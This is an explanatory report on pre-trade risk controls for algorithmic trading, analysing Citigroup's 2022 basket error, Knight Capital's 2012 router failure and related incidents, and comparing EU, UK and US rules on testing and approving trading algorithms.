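RTS 6, like Rule 15c3-5, lets firms look for manipulation after the trade. RTS 6 requires their surveillance software to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the work is manual. A broker may still lack the data to detect manipulation. If another broker sends it many clients' orders through one account, it may see only the combined trading and miss a client who is trading with themselves.

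Legitimate orders that each pass a price check can also do harm together. Suppose an algorithm splits a large purchase into child orders, and each one pushes the price up by half a percent. If the software compares each order with the latest price, none comes close to a 5% limit, but after ten orders the price has risen by about 5%. FINRA suggests also comparing the child orders with the price when the first one went out, so that the firm notices the total movement. RTS 6 requires price collars both for each order and over a period of time. Both methods depend on choosing a sensible period, since a slow enough algorithm can spread the same movement over several periods.

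Each firm's pre-trade checks cover only the orders sent through that firm. A customer with a $10 million credit limit at each of five brokers can build $50 million of exposure without exceeding any of those limits. The SEC's rule for splitting a limit prevents this within one broker, but Rule 15c3-5 does not require brokers to share a limit with one another. If 20 unrelated firms each sell $10 million of the same stock in the same minute, every order may pass its own firm's checks, even though the market has to absorb $200 million of selling.

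## Citigroup's 2022 error and warnings a trader can override

Human approval of individual orders survives mainly in soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can override. Software flags unusual-looking orders, and a person decides whether to send each one to the market. Firms often also set a higher limit on the same measure as a hard block, which the trader cannot override. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London overrode hundreds of warnings without reading them all and released orders worth $196 billion.

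Two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the events of that day. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also covers earlier problems going back to 2018. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

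### 58 million in the wrong field

That morning, a client asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. The trade would leave Citigroup with about $1.075 billion of exposure to share prices. A trader planned to offset part of it by selling a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system.

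The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,700. This created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

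At 08:56, a single pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The window showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading all the warnings would have taken 40 screens. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It also lacked market data, so its warning, at the bottom of the list, did not give the basket's total value.

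A correct $58 million basket would not have triggered any of the warnings about value, so a long list of them was a strong sign of a mistake. The trader overrode the soft blocks anyway, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total.

The FCA rightly criticises the pop-up's design, but poor design does not explain the trader's last click. The confirmation box was short, and the total it showed was more than 3,000 times too large. The trader had probably stopped looking for errors after seeing the expected number in the other field.

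Habit may have contributed too. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the interface may have trained traders to dismiss warnings. An earlier incident in the PRA's notice supports this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits while sending a basket, and the limits then slowed the trades. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody in its European share business monitored whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately.

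### Where the $444 billion went

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by that system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

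According to the FCA's press release, controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through, while according to both notices, $196 billion went forward. The figures differ because the press release also counts as blocked the seven orders, worth $7 billion, that the algorithmic system rejected on arrival. It rejected them because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, not because of a size limit.

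The hard blocks rejected any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They produced 65 warnings for 58 orders, presumably because some orders exceeded both limits. The 646 soft warnings did not stop any orders.

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which kept most of the basket out of the market. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

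The monitoring staff did not stop the sales. The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders was on leave that morning, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 08:48 it handed monitoring over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. This desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, one for every order the system had accepted. Each order was worth more than $25 million, and the display linked them all to the same trader. The desk did not pass the alerts on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause.

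Another team was supposed to watch for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the monitoring desk at 09:31, received no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a rapidly growing $800 million position that would lose money if prices rose. The trader had expected a $1.075 billion position in the other direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering the basket.

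### The missing hard blocks

Citigroup changed its hard blocks within two weeks.

| What the check measured | Soft block | Hard block on May 2 | Hard block after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None | $4 billion |
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | 30% | None for orders sent through algorithms | 95% |

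Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, but the firm never introduced one in Europe. By 2022, New York's limit was $4 billion, which would have rejected the entire $444 billion basket. The volume limit that London already applied to orders sent straight to exchanges would also have rejected it, but London did not apply that limit to orders that passed through an algorithm.

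The $2 billion limit on a single stock was far too high. The 291 orders that passed it averaged about $674 million each. A $250 million limit would have let through at most $73 billion, the total if all 291 had been just small enough to pass, so it would have blocked at least $123 billion more than the actual limit did.

The new hard blocks could still miss smaller mistakes. If a trader types one extra zero, a $58 million basket becomes a $580 million basket, far below the $4 billion limit. Spread across 349 stocks, it averages less than $1.7 million per stock, so it would probably pass the other hard blocks too. The $100 million soft block would produce a warning, but this would prevent the error only if the trader read it.

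### When someone else releases the order

Having someone other than the trader release the order would be an improvement, but that person may know less about the trade, as an earlier loss at Citigroup showed.

In May 2018, a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff on the monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase and did not know about the matching sale. They split the purchase in two and sent an order for 2 million shares to the closing auction with no price limit, but did not send the rest in time. The purchase pushed up the closing price. The shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

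The exchange's hard block had worked, and the loss came from how people handled the rejected orders. Citigroup told the PRA the following month that it would no longer let traders send orders without a price limit unless a senior trading desk head approved them first. This restored human approval for one class of order, and because the class is narrow, the desk head has a better chance of considering each order properly. But the rule did not require anyone to review a basket just because it was large.

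Goldman Sachs had a similar problem in August 2013. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), the firm changed its options trading software without telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading. The next morning, a configuration error turned offers that should have stayed inside the firm into about 16,000 live orders, all priced at $1.

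The SEC (2015) found that a Goldman employee lifted several of the automatic blocks that stopped outgoing messages when there were too many. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* adds that control staff lifted blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The employee believed he had the authority and took the lack of objections as a reason to continue, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). He had not obtained the options traders' authorisation. The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on these blocks and that the staff responsible did not fully understand them.

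Goldman lost $38 million, and could have lost $500 million if exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades. It paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The options traders did not lift the blocks themselves, so the people who traded were somewhat separate from the person who released the orders. But Mission Control did not know about the software change, and a block on message rates shows only that there are too many messages. Someone who looked at the orders would have seen thousands of different options all priced at $1. The SEC noted that the firm's normal daytime price checks would have caught thousands of these orders, but Goldman used much wider limits before the market opened.

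Reviewers can also receive more requests than they can examine carefully. In another Goldman case, the SEC described a team that handled requests to locate shares for short sales when the automated system could not approve them. At the peak, the team received more than 20,000 requests a day. It processed about 98% of held requests through a function in the order management system instead of finding another source of shares for each. At one minute per request, reviewing 20,000 a day by hand would have taken about 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

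### Why not make every block hard?

Citigroup's error is a strong argument for using only hard blocks. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders without anyone having to heed a warning, while the soft blocks depended on a trader who already believed the order was correct. A firm can usually resubmit an order it wrongly rejected, but it may not be able to undo trades it made by mistake.

But a hard block at the level of Citigroup's soft one would also have stopped legitimate trades. The client's trade that morning created an exposure of $1.075 billion, and a single basket offsetting all of it would have been more than ten times the $100 million threshold. Waiting for someone to raise the limit would have been risky, because a 1% fall in share prices before the desk could sell would have cost it almost $11 million.

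Traders also find ways around hard blocks. They can split an order, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018, or change the limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval. Still, a trader who can raise a limit alone can get past the block.

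A hard block can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021, a software bug switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the firm sent more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did.

The best arrangement is probably a hard block at a level no legitimate order should reach, with a soft block below it for orders that might be legitimate. European regulators favour using both. ESMA began a review of firms' controls in January 2024, following the 2022 crash. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had such controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA drew on the results in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm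 CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, hard blocks are mandatory under this guidance and soft blocks are strongly recommended.

In 2026, Britain's FCA again told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, after finding failures that had led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and unintended positions (Jakubowski, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, November 2026).

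FINRA's 2026 report recommends that US firms make soft blocks more than a formality by writing down the steps for deciding whether to release a held order and training traders to follow them. It also recommends that staff record their reasons for each release, that a supervisor review those reasons, and that firms use the results of the reviews when they assess their controls as a whole.

FINRA also recommends having a substitute price, such as the previous day's close, for when a price is missing. This could have prevented the misleading −58,000,000 on the Citigroup trader's screen. A written reason might also have helped. If the trader had described the order as a $58 million hedge, software or a colleague could have compared that figure with the $196 billion awaiting confirmation.

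That comparison would have had to happen before the release, since a supervisor who reads the reason the next day cannot recall the order.

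## Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the checks that were missing

On August 1, 2012, an order router malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer and market maker. For about 45 minutes, the router kept trading on customers' orders that it had already filled, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight had no hard block that applied to the malfunction. When a Citigroup trader entered the wrong basket in 2022, hard blocks stopped more than half of it.

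The most detailed public account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### A retired program on one of eight servers

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, partly for large retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. Its router, SMARS, received parent orders from other Knight systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues.

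On August 1, the NYSE was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for trading individual investors' orders. The program had won approval only a month earlier (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*). Knight had to change SMARS to take part, and its staff may have felt rushed, although the SEC made no finding about this.

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On a server with the new code, "yes" now meant the order was for the NYSE program, but on one with the old code it still started Power Peg.

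Power Peg had originally stopped by itself. It counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and sent no more child orders once it had filled the order. In 2005, Knight wanted to use this counter in another application and moved it to an earlier point in SMARS, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards. A simplified illustration, not Knight's own code, shows the effect:

```
filled = 0
while filled < parent_quantity:
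    send_child_order()
    filled = filled + shares_traded   # the step Knight moved in 2005
```

The last line makes an order for 500 shares end after five trades of 100 shares. Without it, the count of filled shares stays at zero, and the program keeps sending child orders until somebody stops it. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing started Power Peg.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

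### What the router bought and sold

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Another Knight system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Power Peg turned 212 small retail parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so most of them probably looked ordinary on their own.

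Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading volume and the price moved by over 10%. Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). A firm that pushes prices up by buying will usually lose money when it resells the shares.

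Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* later put the trading losses at $457.6 million, or about 6.9 cents per dollar of unwanted positions. Related costs brought the total to $461.1 million.

### The controls that Knight did have

Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at 8:01, after some customers sent orders for pre-market trading. Someone who knew that Power Peg was retired could have found the fault in time, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC does not report how many other automatic emails the same people received, so it is unclear how easy these were to miss.

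Most of Knight's automated checks for mistaken orders ran before orders reached SMARS, in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. The 212 parent orders were valid, so these checks let them through. The mistakes began inside SMARS, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Such a comparison could have been simple. If the 212 orders averaged 1,000 shares each, customers had ordered 212,000 shares in total. Software that stopped SMARS from exceeding that total would have limited it to at most one share for every 1,900 it actually traded. The software would have had to count completed trades and open orders together, because a router may cancel a child order at one exchange and send it to another.

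Knight also had a price cap, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price displayed when SMARS received the parent order. The cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. If it had, it would have helped with some stocks. Assuming that sellers of Wizzard were asking about $3.50, SMARS could have paid no more than $3.83. But the cap would not have blocked any purchases of a stock whose price moved by less than 9.5%, however many shares SMARS bought.

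The unwanted positions collected in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the morning's average rate, Power Peg would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The account ended up holding more than 3,300 times the limit. Knight knew how to connect a limit to a shutdown, because one of its trading groups had strategies that stopped automatically when they lost too much.

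That left people to notice the problem. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open on PMON, Knight's main risk monitoring tool. PMON displayed positions but not their limits, so staff had to remember each limit. It raised no alerts about the firm's exposure, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

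Knight Capital Group still told shareholders in its *Form 10-Q* (2012), the quarterly report it filed after the accident, that senior management and independent risk staff monitored trading in real time. Senior staff were watching on the morning of the accident, but the tool they used could not stop an order.

The NYSE's floor officials also noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to diagnose the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is often a sensible response when new software malfunctions. But the old code was at fault, and orders still arrived with the flag set to "yes", so those seven servers began running Power Peg too.

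### What a firm-wide threshold would have saved

Rule 15c3-5 required Knight to have a firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block further orders, but it had none. How much a threshold would have reduced Knight's losses depends on where Knight would have set it.

The quarterly report shows that at the end of June, Knight held long positions (securities it owned) worth $2.10 billion and short positions (securities it had sold but did not own) worth $1.67 billion. A threshold on the sum of the two would have had to be above $3.77 billion to allow Knight's normal business.

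The estimates below assume that Knight began August 1 with the same $3.77 billion, that its unwanted positions grew evenly to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes (about $2.5 million a second), and that it lost 6.9 cents on each dollar of those positions.

| Hard block | Unwanted positions before it stops orders | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 Account, $2 million | $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
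| Whole firm, $4 billion | $230 million | 1.6 minutes | $16 million |
| Whole firm, $5 billion | $1.23 billion | 8 minutes | $85 million |
| Whole firm, $7.5 billion | $3.73 billion | 25 minutes | $257 million |
| None, as on August 1 | $6.65 billion | 45 minutes | $458 million |

The positions probably grew more slowly at first, while only one server was faulty. If so, Knight would have reached each threshold later, but with the same unwanted positions. The losses in the middle rows may be too high, because Knight made its first trades before it had pushed prices very far.

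A threshold on Knight's net position, its long positions minus its short ones, could have let every order through. Net position is a reasonable measure of a firm's loss if the whole market fell. Knight estimated in its quarterly report that a 10% fall in prices would cost it only $41.9 million before hedges, because gains on its short positions would offset most of the losses on its long ones. But the unwanted long and short positions also nearly cancelled out, leaving a net $350 million. With the usual net position of about $430 million, the total was $780 million, so a $1 billion threshold would never have stopped SMARS if both sides grew evenly.

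A block on the whole firm would also have stopped the Knight systems that were working properly, as would a kill switch that cancels all of a firm's orders. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, objected to kill switches in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012), saying that a problem in one trading area should not shut down an entire firm.

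The limit on the 33 Account looks much better, since it could have stopped SMARS alone. But the $2 million limit may have been too low for a hard block, because the account also held positions from other sources. Nothing happened when the account passed the limit, so Knight had little reason to check whether it was realistic.

### How Knight concluded that it complied

Knight's compliance department began assessing the firm's controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that they were sufficient. The department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, a weakness that Merrill Lynch's reviews shared. Knight's staff did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction or notice that PMON could not block orders.

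Part of the reason may have been that they expected the rule to restrain mainly customers. Flanagan (2012) writes in *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* that pre-trade risk rules had seemed aimed mainly at hedge funds and other customers. Rule 15c3-5 also covers a broker's own systems, but a compliance officer worried about dangerous customers would naturally look for checks where customers' orders came in.

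The written description of Knight's controls was incomplete too. A draft from September 2011 left out the Electronic Trading Group, one of the firm's main sources of orders. Knight added another desk to the description only in July 2012, after that desk had made several mistaken trades. Some employees thought the firm's procedures required them to evaluate controls, while others thought they only had to confirm that the controls existed.

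An earlier accident should have prompted Knight to conduct a wider review. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks tested a disaster recovery system over a weekend and mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning. Knight quoted prices based on this data and lost almost $7.5 million. It then restricted that system and added a line about test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

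In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying, as required, that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all believed that Knight complied.

Nine senior people were ready to vouch for the controls even though the firm had no automated capital threshold. That is more troubling than the faulty wording, because correct wording would not have prevented the accident.

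### Failed checks or missing ones?

Knight's accident can be used as an argument against automated checks. The firm was one of the largest automated traders in the country and had checks at several points, yet missing one server during a software update nearly destroyed it. Automated checks catch only the kinds of errors someone thought to test for, and nobody at Knight had planned for a router that failed to track how many shares it had already traded.

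*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022), which draws partly on 189 interviews with market participants, applies Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to algorithmic trading. The theory holds that large accidents are likely in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Knight fits this description well, because the reused flag, the moved counter and the missed server would have done little harm separately.

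Adding checks can also introduce faults. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with over 30 market participants. One trading firm said that while fixing the code behind a runaway algorithm, it had introduced a bug that caused a second one. At an SEC roundtable that autumn, TD Ameritrade's chief technology officer, Lou Steinberg, warned that automatic kill switches could malfunction like any other software and might do more harm than manual ones (The Regulatory Review, *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable*, 2012).

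The Chicago Fed lists controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including caps on the number of orders sent in a given period and on the positions a firm can take in one day. Either cap would work the same way for a typing error, a faulty counter or a cause nobody had foreseen. The list also includes a limit on losses, but this would have been less reliable at Knight if it had used PMON's late and inaccurate figures.

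Knight had no firm-wide automated threshold, so its losses are not evidence that such thresholds fail. It relied on people instead, and their supervision seems to have failed. Staff had the emails, the positions on PMON and the NYSE's warning. Pressing a switch takes seconds, but Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the cause while the unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute. INSEAD Knowledge emphasises that the computers were so fast that people had little time to stop them, but this explains losses in the first minute better than losses that continued for 45 minutes.

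The evidence about Knight's staff is thin, however, because the SEC's order contains very little about how they understood what was happening. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, argues that the order compares Knight's conduct with the rules and should not be mistaken for an explanation of the accident. The missed server and the email subject line about Power Peg are obvious clues only in hindsight, and staff had to pick them out from everything else that morning. Staff also had a poor monitoring tool, so the case is weak evidence against human supervision when supervisors have good alerts and clear authority to stop trading.

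On balance, the missing checks explain the size of the loss much better than a general failure of automated checks does. Even a loose $7.5 billion threshold would have reduced the loss by about $200 million. But critics of automation are right that a firm can easily fail to notice that a check is missing. Knight's reviews had not found the gap even though Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year.

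Having a person approve each order might not have caught the fault either. A clerk reviewing the 212 parent orders would have had no reason to refuse any of them. A floor broker filling them by hand would have stopped at the right number of shares, but only because the broker would have been doing the router's job.

A check run by someone outside a firm can catch problems the firm misses. Participants at the SEC's roundtable broadly supported kill switches at exchanges, which would automatically suspend a firm that traded more than a preset amount. An exchange could stop the firm without knowing anything about its router. According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better than one with changing limits. Panelists agreed that simplicity mattered but wanted several thresholds and time to talk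 before an exchange suspended a firm. By December, exchanges in the US and Europe were putting such systems in place (Flanagan, 2012, *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*).

### The rescue, the merger and the penalty

The loss severely depleted Knight's capital. At the end of June, the company had about $1.5 billion of shareholders' equity but only $365 million in cash, less than it lost on August 1. TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E-Trade temporarily stopped sending it orders. The SEC refused to reverse the mistaken trades, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*. Joyce thought a firm should be able to undo a genuine error, but reversing the trades would have passed some of the loss to firms that had traded with Knight in good faith.

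On August 6, a group of investors including the investment bank Jefferies, the trading firm GETCO and TD Ameritrade put $400 million into Knight (Knight Capital Group, 2012). In return, they received preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company's shares. Knight said its broker-dealers had met their minimum capital requirements throughout, but the SEC later described "significant net capital problems".

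The SEC announced its $12 million penalty in October 2013. Popper (2012) had put Knight's losses at about $10 million a minute, so the penalty equaled little more than a minute of losses. The SEC found that, besides violating Rule 15c3-5, Knight had marked short sales as ordinary sales and had not located shares to borrow for them. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, released new code, enforced its capital thresholds and responded to incidents.

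Knight had already merged with GETCO on July 1, 2013, to form KCG Holdings, and Joyce resigned two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

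## Testing and signing off trading algorithms before use

Testing Knight's router or checking its installation could have revealed the fault before the market opened. Firms now rely on approving software after testing and before use, instead of having a person approve each order.

European regulators do not let firms substitute human approval of orders for testing the algorithm. In a non-binding supervisory briefing published on February 26, ESMA (2026) considers trading algorithmic if a computer chose an order's price, size or timing, even when a person releases the order. Firms whose traders authorise orders prepared by an algorithm therefore still have to test the program, though they might argue that this isn't algorithmic trading.

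### From the test system to the live market

The FCA's version of RTS 6 requires firms to run a conformance test on their trading algorithms. The test checks that an algorithm reads the exchange's data correctly and works as intended with the system that matches orders. For example, some exchanges might move an order to the back of the queue when a trader changes its size. An algorithm written to assume that the order keeps its place would then overestimate its chance of trading. An algorithm with a terrible strategy could still pass, because the test does not assess strategy. The firm must repeat the test before any material update to the algorithm and after any material change to the exchange's systems.

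The firm also has to show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in a stressed market. It must run its tests on a system separate from the one it trades with. The firm can use an exchange's or a vendor's test system, but it remains responsible for the testing.

Before the algorithm goes live, the firm limits the number of securities it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may hold and the number of venues it may use. For the first week, the firm might allow trading in two companies' shares, with orders of up to £1,000 and a total position of up to £20,000. RTS 6 does not specify how small the first limits should be or how quickly the firm may raise them. A person designated by senior management then authorises the launch.

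If the firm wants to use the algorithm in Frankfurt, it must adapt its tests to that market. A designated person must review any material change to the live system before the firm makes it, and larger changes need a more thorough review. The firm must also tell the trader in charge, the compliance staff and the risk staff about changes to what its systems do.

Once a year, the risk staff assess all the firm's algorithms and its approval procedures, then write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. The assessment includes a capacity test, in which the firm's systems must handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

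The FCA's articles on testing and deployment date from January 2021, and the article on the annual assessment took its present form in October 2025. In a newer briefing, ESMA expects EU firms to explain each year whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. CMS suggests that British firms may find the briefing useful because their rules are so similar.

### Lighter rules in the United States

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, from March 2015, says US brokers must have procedures for reviewing and testing algorithms, but most of the details are suggestions. Someone other than the programmer should test the code, and the firm should validate it more than once before release. A new strategy should start small and grow only as results confirm it works. FINRA also suggests keeping a short description of each algorithm, so that compliance staff can understand its purpose without reading the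 code. It based most of these suggestions on its own examinations and investigations, and concedes that a reasonable programme will not foresee every failure.

FINRA then began requiring some people who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders. Since January 30, 2017, the rule has covered anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or convertible bonds, and anyone who supervises that work day to day. FINRA announced the requirement in Regulatory Notice 16-21, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *FINRA Adopts Rule Relating to Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2016) describes. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016) summarises the reasoning that, because people build all algorithms, those people should be qualified and easy to identify if their work causes harm.

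The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2016) gives the example of a head trader who describes a strategy to a lead developer, who then directs a team of programmers. The trader and the lead developer must register, which involves passing an exam and continuing their training, but the junior programmers do not have to. FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result followed the rules. However, it justified the exam as a way for developers to learn securities regulation, and passing it does not show that a developer would notice a coding error such as a misplaced counter in a router.

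If a firm buys a finished algorithm and does not significantly modify it, nobody there has to register as its designer, but the person who monitors its performance must still be registered.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT, proposed stricter, compulsory controls for automated trading on futures exchanges. According to Mondaq (2016), trading firms would have had to test their systems in a separate environment before use and record who changed the source code, when and why. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, noted that exchanges would also have had to provide test environments. Some firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and hand over source code without a subpoena.

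The CFTC dropped the plan in June 2020 by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), CFTC chairman Heath Tarbert objected to the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought the rule would have kept a 2015 list of controls in place while markets changed. Many commenters had opposed the registration and source code requirements. Testing was not among the main objections the CFTC listed, though the complaint about overly prescriptive rules may have covered it. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, argued that a few unpopular ideas were no reason to discard the rest. He has a good case on testing, since a firm can test its code without showing it to the government.

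The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies to exchanges, not trading firms. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, run pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. A trading firm must test its algorithm only if the exchange or another rule requires it.

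| Rules | Who must act | Testing before use | Approval or registration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | EU and UK investment firms | Required in detail | A designated person approves each algorithm | In force |
| Notice 15-09 | US brokers | Procedures required, details suggested | Approval suited to the size of the change | Guidance since 2015 |
| Notice 16-21 | Designers and developers at US brokers | Not covered | Registration and an exam | In force since 2017 |
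| Regulation AT | Automated futures traders | Required | Registration for some firms | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| CFTC risk principles | US futures exchanges | Up to each exchange | None for algorithms | In force since 2021 |

Critics such as the campaign group Better Markets called the principles imprecise and doubted that exchanges' incentives matched the public's. The CFTC answered that exchanges want orderly markets and that it can enforce broad principles, as it did against a clearing house in 2019. That case shows the CFTC can punish an institution for its own inadequate procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that exchanges will demand enough testing from the trading firms that bring them business.

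Behnam also cited reports that the data generated by trading in Eurodollar futures rose tenfold in the autumn of 2019. The exchange increased its penalties for excessive messages and began disconnecting repeat offenders. RTS 6 does not govern that market, but a firm that had tested its systems at only twice their previous maximum might have struggled with the surge. The reports may, however, have compared the surge with an ordinary period instead of a recent peak.

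### Ten British trading firms in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published on August 21, 2025, covered ten small, medium and large principal trading firms, which mostly trade their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine some areas more closely.

Most of the firms had formal procedures for releasing algorithms and a clear definition of a material change. Firms generally introduced algorithms slowly, and the FCA praised those that sent small pilot trades and studied the results. Many repeated the full review when they took an established algorithm to a new market. Some updated their simulations quickly after each episode of market stress, and some ran many more conformance tests than the exchange required.

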